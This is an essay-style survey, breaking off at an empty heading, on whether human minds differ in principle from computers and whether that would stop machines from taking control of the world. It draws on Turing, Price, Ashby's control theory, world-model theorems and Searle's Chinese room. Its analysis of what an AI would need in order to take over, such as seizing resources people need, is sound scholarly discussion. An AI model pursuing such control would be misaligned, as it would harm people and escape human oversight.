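# Whether Human Minds Differ in Principle from Computers, and Whether a Difference Would Limit Machines' Control of the World

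## Two questions: is there a difference, and would it matter?

Since the first electronic computers, philosophers, mathematicians and scientists have argued about whether the human mind has something that no computer could have. Their suggestions include understanding, a will, conscious experience, a feeling for the sublime and the ability to write philosophy. Some of those who believe in such a difference conclude that machines will never take control of the world, because they lack something they would need to do so.

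The belief that human minds differ in principle from computers is separate from the conclusion that such a difference would limit machines' control of the world. Price (2013) distinguishes the two in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the New York Times. He supposes that minds and computers do differ fundamentally, and that computers will therefore never write philosophy or appreciate the sublime. He then asks what reason that would give anyone to think that machines could not control the Earth's environment far better than people do.

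The philosopher Huw Price came to the subject more or less by chance, when he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident with artificial intelligence (AI) as of heart disease or cancer. Price had seen no strong case for quite that much pessimism, but he thought that intelligence was close to escaping the limits of biology, and he saw no compelling reason to be confident that people would come through the change well. When he wrote the essay, he was setting up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with Tallinn and the cosmologist Martin Rees.

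Price had to answer the objection that nobody knows what intelligence is, so talk of machines having more of it means little. He suggested asking what intelligence does. Roughly, it has made human beings much better than any other species at controlling their surroundings. We can then ask whether machines might be even better at this, without using the word "intelligence" at all. He thought much the same reply worked against people who take comfort in a fundamental difference between minds and computers.

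Price's reply is a question, so it does not show that control is possible without philosophy or the sublime. It shows only that anyone who relies on their absence must explain why it matters. He also thought that objections to the word "control" would be weak, since machines already control things in some sense, as when they drive cars. That is true, but controlling the terrestrial environment is a much larger task than driving a car. In the sense relevant to this dispute, control means reliably bringing an environment into chosen states, or keeping it there, despite disturbances. A thermostat does this for one variable in one room, and whether the same kind of ability can extend to a planet is an empirical question.

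### What a computer is, and what no computer can do

Until the middle of the twentieth century, thousands of people worked as "computers", doing calculations by rote with paper and pencil. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explained the electronic machine as a stand-in for such a clerk. It has a store in place of the clerk's paper, a unit that performs single operations, and a part that makes sure the machine carries out its instructions in the right order. A typical instruction is to add the numbers in two positions of the store. Conditional instructions are the important ones, because they let a short list of instructions govern a very long process. With these, the machine jumps to a different place in the list if some position holds a zero, and otherwise continues to the next instruction.

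Alan Turing, the British mathematician who wrote that paper, had already described an idealised version in 1936. A Turing machine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* sets it out, has a tape of unlimited length divided into squares, with one symbol to a square, and a finite number of internal states. A finite table of rules governs it. Each rule fixes, for a given state and a given symbol under the reading head, which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. With Q for the set of states and Σ for the set of symbols, the table is a function

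δ : Q × Σ → Σ × {L, R} × Q.

A machine with two states can print alternating 0s and 1s forever. In the first state, it writes 0, moves right and enters the second state. In the second, it writes 1, moves right and returns to the first.

A function is Turing computable if some table of this kind yields its values, no matter how many steps or how much tape it needs. Turing also showed how to build a universal machine, which takes the table of any other Turing machine as data and does what that machine would do. This is why he could write in 1950 that all digital computers are in a sense equivalent, given enough storage and speed. A trained neural network running on a digital computer belongs to the same class, because it consists of a very large set of stored numbers that the computer multiplies and adds by fixed rules. It belongs there even though a training process, rather than a programmer,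 set the numbers. Turing wanted to allow for machines whose builders could not satisfactorily explain how they worked.

Some tasks are impossible for all of these machines. The usual example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a machine H could do this. Then we could build a second machine, D, that takes the description of a program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own description. If it would stop, D runs for ever; otherwise, D stops. If D is given its own description, it must stop if it runs for ever and run for ever if it stops, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. Faster chips and more memory don't help, because the definition of a Turing machine already allows unlimited time and tape.

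In the strictest sense, a difference in principle between minds and computers would be a capacity that minds have and that no computer could have, however fast, large or well designed. Weaker kinds of inability are easy to confuse with this. Some Turing-computable functions cannot be computed in practice, because the calculation would need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. Many other tasks are simply ones that nobody has yet got a machine to do.

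Turing thought that most confident statements about what machines will never do were of this last sort. His examples included being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new. He observed that people usually offered no support for such statements, and he suspected that they rested on an unconscious induction. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, finds each of them ugly and good for one narrow purpose, and concludes that machines must be like that. He compared this to English children concluding that everybody speaks English. He attributed many of the limitations on the list to the very small storage of most machines. The computer at Manchester, which he used as his example, held about 165,000 binary digits. He was asking whether some imaginable computer would do well, rather than how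 the available ones would perform.

Some such claims could still be true under his diagnosis, but each needs a reason that would hold even for machines quite unlike the ones people have met. The halting problem comes with such a reason, while "No program I have used has ever made me laugh" is evidence only about the programs that person has used.

Turing proved that his universal machine can imitate any Turing machine. People often take him to have proved that it can imitate any machine whatever, including the brain, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* firmly rejects this reading. The thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out every "effective" method, meaning one that a person could follow by rote, in finitely many exact steps, with no insight or ingenuity. It leaves open whether some physical process does what no Turing machine can. The encyclopedia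 describes whether nature permits such "hypercomputation" as an unanswered empirical question. So the belief that the brain does something uncomputable contradicts no theorem. But an uncomputable process in the brain would separate minds from computers in Turing's sense but not from machines in general, since engineers might one day build that process into a device.

### The argument from difference

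The full argument that humans are safe because their minds differ from computers is as follows, where X is whichever capacity its defender has in mind.

1. Human minds have X.
2. No computer can have X.
3. Control of the world needs X, in that X does work for human controllers which any controller must somehow get done.
4. Nothing other than X can do that work.

Therefore no computer can take control of the world.

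The argument is valid, but all the effort usually goes into its first half. Philosophers have written at length on whether computers could understand or feel, yet proving that they couldn't would not settle whether they could take control. Suppose we grant that no computer will ever enjoy strawberries and cream, an example from Turing's list. Nobody would conclude that computers can't take over power stations, because nobody believes premise 3 when X is the enjoyment of dessert. Turing admitted that the example might strike readers as frivolous, but the logic is the same when X is something grander. A proof that no machine could be moved by a mountain range would not show that machines can't take control. That would take two further arguments, one that being moved by mountains helps a controller and another that nothing else could do the same job. Price is in effect asking for premises 3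 and 4.

Turing thought a machine's inability to enjoy strawberries mattered because it contributes to other disabilities, such as difficulty in being friends with people in the ordinary way. A capacity that seems to have no practical use can therefore matter indirectly. If friendship brings trust, and trust brings cooperation, then people might cooperate less with a machine that could not share their pleasures. So premise 3 can be true of an unlikely X, and one has to trace X's effects before dismissing it.

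Much of the argument's appeal also comes from a change in the meaning of X partway through. Turing quotes the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson's Lister Oration of 1949, in which Jefferson would not agree that machine equals brain until a machine wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and knew that it had written it. Feeling of that kind is a plausible candidate for X in premise 2, since it is hard to say how one would build it or recognise it. Premise 3 is plausible for a different X, such as skill with words and judgement about what will move a reader. If X means the felt emotion in one premise and the skill in another, the conclusion does not follow. Words like "understanding", "will" and "creativity" can cause the same mistake, because each has an inner sense and an outer one.

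### A test by behaviour

Whether lacking X would limit a machine's control depends on how X affects behaviour. A controller acts on its environment only through its outputs, such as movement, speech, electrical signals or payments. If two controllers would produce the same outputs in all the same circumstances, they would bring about the same states of the world. So if X never affects behaviour, a machine without X could match every output of a being that has it, and lacking X cannot limit what the machine controls. The lack of X might still matter enormously in other ways, for instance to whether anyone could wrong the machine by switching it off.

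"Behaviour" has to include what a system would do in situations that have not come up. Otherwise, a program could pass the test by matching a pilot on a thousand recorded flights, even if it would fail in an unfamiliar storm that the pilot could handle.

If X does affect behaviour, the next question is whether a machine could get the same effect by other means. Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a human by typed answers alone, provides a small example. Critics had said that the interrogator could always identify the machine because it would make no mistakes in arithmetic. Turing answered that the machine would make mistakes on purpose. Its typed answers could then look the same as those of a person who makes mistakes from tiredness or haste, even though the machine is never tired or hasty.

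Someone who claims that a machine could not produce the effect can argue either that it is uncomputable, so no table of rules produces it, or that it is too complex for anyone to reproduce, even if it is computable in theory or at least not provably uncomputable. Even a believer in an immaterial soul has to choose between these arguments if the soul moves the body, because the body's behavior then has a pattern, and one can ask whether a computer could produce that pattern or something close enough for the purpose.

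Both ways out have defenders among critics of the philosopher David Chalmers. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers argued that machines far more intelligent than people are likely within centuries if nothing intervenes. Twenty-six commentaries followed. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he counted about seven of them as wholeheartedly sceptical, three of which took on his arguments in detail.

Selmer Bringsjord placed human minds in a class above Turing machines because he held that they can do things no Turing machine can compute. He confined AI to the lower class and concluded that it could never catch up. Chalmers saw little reason to place people so high, and he also replied that intelligence is not the same as computational class. If people are within the range of Turing machines, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all fit inside that range, and nothing shows that Einstein is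 near the top of it. If people are above that range, they got there by some natural process, which an artificial system might use too. To extend his argument from intelligence to control, Bringsjord would also have to show that controlling an environment requires these uncomputable abilities, not just that people have them.

Arkady Plotnitsky argued that the brain may be too complex to copy in any reasonable time. Chalmers allowed a century for simulating cells and their connections, another for whatever internal structure remained, and a third for the body and its surroundings, though he admitted that these were seat-of-the-pants figures. The opposing view is also a guess unless its supporters can explain at what point the brain becomes too complex to simulate. Complexity can delay a machine for a long time without amounting to a difference in principle, and a machine that gets the same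 effect by other means does not have to copy a brain.

People's beliefs about whether a machine is conscious could affect how much control it gains, even if consciousness never changed what the machine did. People might cooperate with one another, obey one another and sign contracts because they take each other to be conscious, and might refuse to do so with a machine. This looks like a gap in the test, but the effect comes from the belief, not from consciousness itself. People form the belief from a thing's behaviour and what they know of its construction, so they could cooperate with a machine they wrongly took to be conscious and refuse a conscious one they believed was not conscious.

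Chalmers relied on much the same separation in 2010. He sorted the objections to human-level AI into two groups. He traced the claim that no computer could reproduce what the brain does to J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose, and the claim that a computer might reproduce it all and still have no mind to John Searle and Ned Block. He set the second group aside by stipulating that, for his argument, intelligence was a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave. If systems produce apparently superintelligent outputs, he wrote, they will have "a transformative impact on the rest of the world", whether or not they are truly conscious or intelligent. Anyone who wants to know what will happen therefore does not need to settle whether such systems have minds. The remark is conditional, so it gives no reason to expect such outputs, and it does not answer Searle on the nature of mind.

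### Four positions

Since there are two questions, a person can combine the answers in four ways, and each combination has had serious defenders.

Turing is the clearest case of someone who saw neither a difference nor a limit. In 1950 he examined the proposed differences and found none convincing, though he called his own expectations conjectures. He also named a motive for believing in a difference. People like to think that humanity is superior to the rest of creation, and they would most like it to be *necessarily* superior, because then it could not lose its commanding position. He thought this called for consolation more than refutation. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, he said that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He gave much less argument for this than for the claim that machines could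 think, and it is better read as a forecast.

Price argues that even if human minds differ in principle from computers, the difference need not limit machines' control of the world. He doesn't believe in the difference, and has separate arguments from biology against it, but someone who does believe in it could still accept that no limit follows. A post on Oxford University Press's blog grants the difference for the sake of argument, and argues that Searle's reassurance about robot uprisings fails even if his case against computer consciousness succeeds. Price's example is an automated furniture factory, which nobody expects to do philosophy but which might still be dangerous if it seized resources that people need to live.

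Searle accepts both the difference and the limit. In a 2014 review for the New York Review of Books, quoted in Hibbard's *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014), he called the prospect of superintelligent computers rising up to kill everyone "not a real danger", because such machines literally have no intelligence, motivation, autonomy or agency. He allowed that behaviour is enough for flying aeroplanes or winning at chess, but claimed that malice has to be real, and that it cannot be real without consciousness. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, reaches the same two conclusions by a very different argument. It holds that minds are complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture well enough for a computer to reproduce it. Under the test by behaviour, Searle can grant that a machine produces all the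 right outputs, but he must then explain how something missing inside it could limit what it does. Landgrebe and Smith avoid this problem because they deny that a machine can produce those outputs, but their argument works only if no other method can get round the complexity and if control depends on it.

The fourth position is that there are limits on machines' control of the world that have nothing to do with any difference between minds and computers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a view of this sort. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes four theses that it attributes to them: that advanced AI will spread slowly through society once it exists, that there are strict speed limits to its progress, that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible, and that people can keep the risk down by controlling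 AI systems without also giving them the right goals. This is a critic's wording, and it may be sharper than Narayanan and Kapoor would choose. None of these theses depends on what it is like to be a machine, or on whether a machine understands anything. Somebody could accept that computers can have every capacity of the human mind and still believe that slow-moving institutions and deliberate safeguards will keep them from taking over. So if the argument from difference fails, we lose one reason for thinking that machines cannot take control, but that doesn't show that they will.

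## What it takes to control an environment

What control involves determines whether a machine would need understanding, feelings or philosophical ability to take control. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, has exact results about what control requires in simple cases. AI researchers have recently proved more general results about what a capable controller must contain.

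### Control, influence, prediction and ruling

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) explained control, which they called regulation, with the example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The disturbances are the angle of the bird's approach, the direction of the wind and any awkwardness in the hunter's stance. A good outcome is a hit. The hunter's brain is a good regulator if its response, combined with whatever disturbances occur, produces a hit.

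A claim that something is in control is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which outcomes count as good, which disturbances the controller can handle, and how reliably it handles them. Conant and Ashby's definition requires success every time, which no hunter achieves, so in practice we have to settle for a high probability of success. The phrase "control of the world" specifies none of these things. A machine that kept the carbon dioxide in the air within a chosen range would control something on a planetary scale, but it might have no influence on who won an election.

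Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, give a definition that covers control over time. They treat the controller and its environment as a pair. At each step the controller acts, the environment changes and sends back a sensor reading, and the controller's internal state changes in response. An observer chooses a "good set" G of states for the pair. For a thermostat, G might contain every state in which the room is between 19 °C and 25 °C. If h is the rule that takes each state of the pair to the next one, the controller is a good regulator when there is some region W of states such that

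W is not empty, W ⊆ G, and h(w) is in W for every w in W.

If the pair starts in W, it stays in G forever. This definition is broad enough that a brick in a cellar that always stays at 20 °C would satisfy it, so it helps to require that control holds *despite disturbances* that would push the environment out of the good set without the controller. The starting point also matters, since a thermostat may hold a warm room steady for years but be unable to bring one that starts at −30 °C up to temperature.

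Control in this sense differs from influence, which is changing things without steering them. A large volcanic eruption can cool the whole planet for a year or two, but the volcano doesn't control the climate, because nothing about it would adjust the cooling if it went too far. A machine could likewise do terrible harm through influence without controlling much. Control also differs from prediction, since astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but can't change it.

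Ruling means holding recognised authority over people. A constitutional monarch may reign for decades without controlling the national budget. An engineer who operates a dam's gates controls a river but has no authority over anyone. A machine could not rule people who refused to recognise its authority, but it might still control things they depend on. Authority is also a means of control, because a ruler can act through everyone who obeys.

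### Feedback and anticipation

A thermostat controls a room's temperature through a feedback loop. Someone sets a goal of 20 °C, and the thermostat compares it with the reading from a sensor. If the reading is 18 °C, the thermostat switches the heating on. The warmer air raises the next reading, and once the reading passes 20 °C, the thermostat switches the heating off. This process doesn't need information about why the room was cold. An open window and a frosty night both lower the reading, and the same response corrects both if the heater is powerful enough.

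The weakness of this method is that the controller reacts only after something has gone wrong. Conant and Ashby use a cow to compare it with an alternative. A centre in the cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. When ice-cold air blows past the cow, however, nerves in the skin detect it and the body responds before the blood cools, so the temperature in the brain rises without falling first. The body then uses feedback from errors only as a reserve.

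Conant and Ashby called control by error "demonstrably inferior", because some variation in the outcome always remains. Control by cause can in principle be perfect. But it works only if the controller's responses reflect how causes lead to effects, as the cow's reflex reflects that cold air will cool its blood. So prediction can make control much better, though it is not itself control.

### Requisite variety

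A controller also needs enough different things to do. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, expressed this as the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). In the version given in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, it reads

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K.

V stands for variety, which we can measure as the logarithm of the number of distinct possibilities. D is the set of disturbances, and R is the set of responses available to the controller. E is the set of outcomes still possible for whatever the controller is trying to hold steady. K is buffering, the variety that the surroundings absorb without the controller acting, as thick walls do for a heated room.

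Suppose a disturbance can leave a dial at any of eight positions, numbered 0 to 7. The controller sees the dial perfectly but has only two responses, leaving it alone or turning it halfway round. Its best policy is to leave the dial alone at positions 0 to 3 and turn it at positions 4 to 7, so that it always ends at one of four positions, 0 to 3. No policy can reduce the number of outcomes further, because the controller must use the same response for at least four of the eight disturbances, and those lead to at least four different outcomes. In bits (logarithms to base 2), this is 3 − 1 − 0 = 2, which corresponds to four outcomes. Even a cleverer controller would need eight different responses to bring the dial to 0 every time.

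The calculation assumes that the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different outcomes, and that there is no buffering. Both assumptions can fail. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of a bacterium that can only change the rate of its random movements, but still finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment because blind wandering usually brings it somewhere favourable. The popular slogan that a controller needs at least as much variety as its environment is therefore false as a general rule.

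A controller with few basic actions can make up for that with time and memory, because a response can consist of several actions. If the controller of the dial can only leave it or turn it by one position, but can act seven times before anyone checks the result, it can turn the dial by any total from 0 to 7. Its two basic actions then give it eight responses, which is enough for perfect control.

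In a later paper, *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems*, Ashby connected his law with Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message. Similarly, a controller can remove the effects of disturbances only as far as its own capacity allows.

This rules out controlling every detail of a society or a planet, since the possible disturbances are unlimited, but not controlling a few things that matter. Keeping the Earth's average temperature within a range does not require a separate response to every storm, whereas deciding what each person does every day would take an enormous number of responses. Ashby wrote about such cases too. Psych Safety's guide to his book, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, describes his "very large system" as one too big to specify fully, so a controller has to manage it without knowing all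 of it.

We can't use the law to work out how hard it would be to control a whole country, because nobody knows how to count the disturbances or the buffering. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, warns that applying it to institutions and nations is arguably "more art than science". The law does establish that the limit depends on the number and effects of a controller's responses, whether the controller is a person or a machine. A government gets round its limits by employing many officials, and a machine could do so by running many devices or paying people to act for it.

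### Must a good controller be a model?

Conant and Ashby's paper is best known for its title, which claims that nothing can regulate a system well without being a model of it. The proof, known as the good regulator theorem, establishes much less than the title suggests. Taken at face value, the title implies that control requires some kind of knowledge, which sceptics might argue machines can't have.

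The proof involves a system in some state S, a regulator that makes a response R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. In each state the regulator may choose its response at random, with fixed probabilities. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as optimal if it makes the entropy of Z as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the same thing happens every time. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its response by a fixed rule,

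h : S → R,

which assigns one response to each state of the system.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that every response an optimal regulator makes in a given state must lead to the same outcome. If some responses led to outcome A and others to outcome B, the regulator could make the outcomes less spread out by shifting some probability towards whichever is already more common overall, so it would not be optimal. The second step is to keep one response for each state and drop the rest, which leaves a fixed rule without changing any outcome.

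Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its responses are a function of the system's states. This is a very weak sense of "model", because the function could be constant. If the best policy is to leave the heater on all the time, then a heater stuck on is a model of the room, even though it contains no information that would let anybody predict the temperature.

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, thought no mathematics paper he had come across had a more misleading title and summary than Conant and Ashby's. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) points out that the proof also assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, which real controllers almost never have. The word "every" in the title is wrong too, since Conant and Ashby themselves admitted that some equally successful regulators are not models, and described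 these as unnecessarily complex. Low entropy is a strange standard of success, because a room stuck at 45 °C has just as little entropy as one held at 20 °C.

Artificial-life researchers have built many apparent counterexamples, simple simulated creatures and robots that do their tasks with no obvious model inside. Virgo and colleagues account for these with a new theorem. Whenever something is a good regulator by their definition, an observer can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about the environment that change with its sensor readings. But the beliefs may be trivial, never amounting to more than "the environment is somewhere in the good region". The observer also supplies the interpretation, so another observer could attribute different beliefs to the same system.

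Wentworth instead asked when a regulator would need a model in a fuller sense. In his version, the regulator receives some information, stores some of it, and then receives more information before it acts. The later information determines which of many problems it faces. If the regulator makes optimal decisions, stores as little as possible, and might face a rich enough range of problems, its memory must be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the possible states of the system, given what it has seen. It has to keep every relevant fact because the problem isn't settled until the later information arrives. A thermostat doesn't need such a memory because it faces the same problem every time.

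Even if a system has this stronger kind of model, we can't infer from that whether it is conscious. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the idea that minds are computations, accepts that regulation needs internal models but observes that nobody thinks a thermostat is conscious just because it has an internal model.

### World models in capable agents

Researchers use "world model" for several things, including simulators learned from data and programs that generate video. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a world model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose. For control, the important kind is one that lets a controller predict the results of its actions. Two theorems from Google DeepMind show that certain capable agents must have learned world models, in precisely defined senses.

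Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, considered agents that keep making good decisions when their surroundings change. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The treatment cures some diseases and causes side effects, so symptoms no longer indicate quite the same things. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients to relearn the job. To sort the patients correctly by risk, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

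The theorem concerns an agent that makes the best possible decision after every change in a large class of changes to the variables in its environment, including random mixtures of changes. For almost all decision tasks the theorem covers, the agent's decisions determine the complete network of causes and effects that bear on its success. An investigator can recover this network by asking what the agent would decide under different mixtures, finding the exact mixture at which its decision changes, and using these points to work out the probabilities and causal links. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the investigator gets an approximate network, whose error grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall in performance when that shortfall is small.

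The proof makes the demanding assumption that the agent can cope with changes to every variable. It also covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the environment, such as diagnosis or classification, so it excludes control. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to tasks in which the agent acts on the environment, but they did not prove this.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a result about agents that act. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can always see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent receives goals such as "reach this state, then that one, then take this action", including goals that offer a choice of routes to success. For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's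 probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

From such an agent's choices alone, an investigator can work out the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose we want to know how often a robot's push opens a sticky door. We have the robot step left or right, then push the closed door 100 times. If it stepped left, it succeeds if the door opens at most 30 times, and if it stepped right, it succeeds if the door opens more than 30 times. If a push works about half the time, a competent robot steps right. We then raise the threshold and repeat the test. The robot starts stepping left at about 50, which tells us that a push works about half the time. We needn't look inside the robot or watch it push anything.

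The model becomes more accurate as the agent handles longer goals. If an action has a 50 per cent chance of leading to some state, and the agent succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent, the model's estimate of that probability is off by at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and about 0.03 for goals of 501. For rare events, the error can be large relative to the probability itself, so an agent can meet the standard without learning about some unlikely transitions. That would matter for control of a planet, where an unlikely event can be catastrophic.

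Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents did not meet the theorem's assumptions, because each failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals. This suggests that the result does not depend on near-perfect agents, though an environment with 20 states is tiny.

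They also proved that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have learned a model at all. Even when its choices are optimal, they may provide no information about the probabilities. This fits the thermostat, which has a single goal and responds only to the present temperature. An agent needs a model when it pursues varied goals over many steps.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the original proof to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that act partly at random. The paper also showed that the result holds for agents competent at a smaller set of goals. An agent that acts partly at random must still learn about its environment, although the model an investigator can recover from its choices is less accurate.

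These theorems show that an agent's behaviour contains the information in its model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. Richens and Everitt conclude that robust control requires "understanding", a word they put in quotation marks and use to mean a learned causal model. Critics such as Searle would deny that having such a model is understanding in the full sense.

Still, the theorems affect the argument from difference. They imply that a machine able to achieve a wide range of long-term goals, in an environment that fits the assumptions, must have a model of that environment. So a sceptic can't argue that such a machine would be unable to take control because it learns only surface patterns and has no model of the world. The sceptic would have to argue that no machine will become that competent. Richens and colleagues see an obstacle here, since an agent can't reliably pursue long-term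 goals in a domain whose workings it can't feasibly learn. But the obstacle applies to any agent, "natural or artificial".

### Success across many environments

Price suggested asking what intelligence does rather than what it is. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already expressed a similar idea mathematically in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Controlling one environment is then a single case of this more general ability.

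Their formula covers every environment that a computer program could simulate and that limits the agent's total reward to a fixed amount. For each environment, we multiply the agent's expected total reward by 2 to the power of −k, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. We then add up the results. Simple environments count for much more than complicated ones, so an environment with a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program.

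The definition does not refer to consciousness or being human, which makes it useful for comparing people with machines, but it has serious weaknesses. No program can calculate the length of the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is computable only in the limit, so turning it into a practical test is not straightforward. The weights also depend on which programming language we choose.

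The weighting comes from Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The weighting is especially problematic for questions about taking over the world, because the Earth is a single, very complicated environment and so has almost no weight in the total. An agent could score very well and still be useless at controlling anything on Earth, and a machine that was very good at controlling the Earth but bad at everything else would score poorly.

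### From driving a car to open-ended control

Price defended the word "control" by pointing to machines that drive cars, and driving fits the definition. The good states are those in which the car is in its lane, at a suitable speed and clear of other vehicles. Bends, gusts of wind and braking drivers are disturbances, and the machine keeps measuring and correcting. So anyone who claims that control *as such* requires consciousness or a sense of the sublime must say either that these machines have it or that they don't control their cars, and neither option is attractive.

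But the example only partly supports Price's argument. A passenger chooses the destination, and engineers decide what counts as driving safely. Road builders and lawmakers have also removed many disturbances in advance, by providing smooth surfaces, lane markings and rules that other drivers mostly follow, so much of the control is what Ashby calls buffering. The car also relies on people for energy and repairs. A machine that controlled the terrestrial environment would have to manage without most of this help or arrange it for itself, and some people would presumably be trying to stop it.

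The world-model theorems give some reason to think that competence at a few tasks can extend to others. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model of an environment is enough to find good decisions for any objective within it. Richens and colleagues prove their main result using only a small set of simple goals, so an agent that has mastered those goals has, in principle, the knowledge it needs for many others. Turning that knowledge into plans may still take a great deal of computation. The knowledge is also limited to one environment. A model of how vehicles move does not include banks or power stations, and a machine that only has to keep to a lane may never need a model of much else.

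Open-ended control could also come from combining narrow controllers, which is largely how people achieve it. Nobody understands the whole of an electricity grid, a food supply or an army, but institutions set goals for many specialised people and devices and correct them when they stray from those goals. A thousand self-driving cars don't form such an institution unless something coordinates them, and the coordinator has to handle a much wider range of goals and disturbances than any single car does.

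Price is therefore right that the word "control" is safe to use, but going from controlling cars to controlling a planet needs a separate argument. None of the results above identifies a point between the two at which a controller would need something new and distinctively human. This is weaker evidence that no such point exists than it sounds, because the theorems assume finite environments with fixed rules, which may not describe the real world.

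According to this body of theory, a controller needs information about its environment, enough different actions to counter the disturbances that matter, and a goal, meaning that its actions favour some states over others. The mathematics is the same whether or not such a goal amounts to a real desire. If the controller must pursue many goals over long periods, it also needs a usable model of what its actions will bring about. Conscious experience, the sublime and philosophy are not among these requirements, but any of them could still matter if it were the only way to meet one. For instance, someone might argue that a machine can't form an accurate model of human beings without sharing their feelings. The theory doesn't settle that, nor does it explain how a machine would acquire the sensors, equipment and cooperation that large-scale control requires.

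## Understanding: the Chinese room and what control needs

Many philosophers use "understanding" to mean something more demanding than a learned causal model, and some of them think no computer could ever have it.

"Understanding" can mean two things. *Functional understanding* is the ability to use information correctly across new situations, and we judge it by what a system can do. Someone has a functional understanding of a bus timetable if she can work out when to leave home, what to do after missing a connection and which buses won't run on a public holiday. *Intrinsic understanding* is grasping meanings oneself, rather than handling symbols that have meaning only for others. The symbols in a printed timetable, for example, mean something only to its readers. People usually have both kinds of understanding together, so everyday speech doesn't separate them, but the best-known argument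 against computer understanding does.

### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. People who hear the story answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, even though this is never stated. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that a machine running such a program literally understood the story.

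The American philosopher John Searle thought this was plainly wrong. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he imagines being locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, so the characters are meaningless squiggles to him. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him what symbols to hand back. He can follow all the rules by looking only at the shapes of the symbols. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the symbols he hands back answers.

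After a while, he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers become so good at writing them, that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from those of native Chinese speakers. He also answers questions about English stories, and to a reader outside the room both sets of answers are equally good. But he understands only the English stories. Since he does everything a computer running the program would do, running the program can't be enough for understanding Chinese.

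Searle later condensed the argument into what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls his "derivation from axioms". It has three premises:

1. Programs are formal, in that they specify operations on symbols by shape alone.
2. Minds have contents, in that thoughts are about things such as hamburgers.
3. Form by itself does not suffice for content.

It follows that running a program is not enough by itself to have a mind. The thought experiment is meant to support the third premise, and most of the controversy is about that premise.

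Searle denied only that anything could understand *solely* because it runs the right program. He had no doubt that a machine could think, because he regarded brains as machines of a special kind. He also allowed that chemical processes unlike ours might produce understanding, and compared this to the question of whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. To conclude from the Chinese room that no computer can have intrinsic understanding, we must also assume that a computer's hardware contributes nothing relevant of its own. Even then, engineers might build an artificial device that understood by some other means.

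### The system, the robot and the simulated brain

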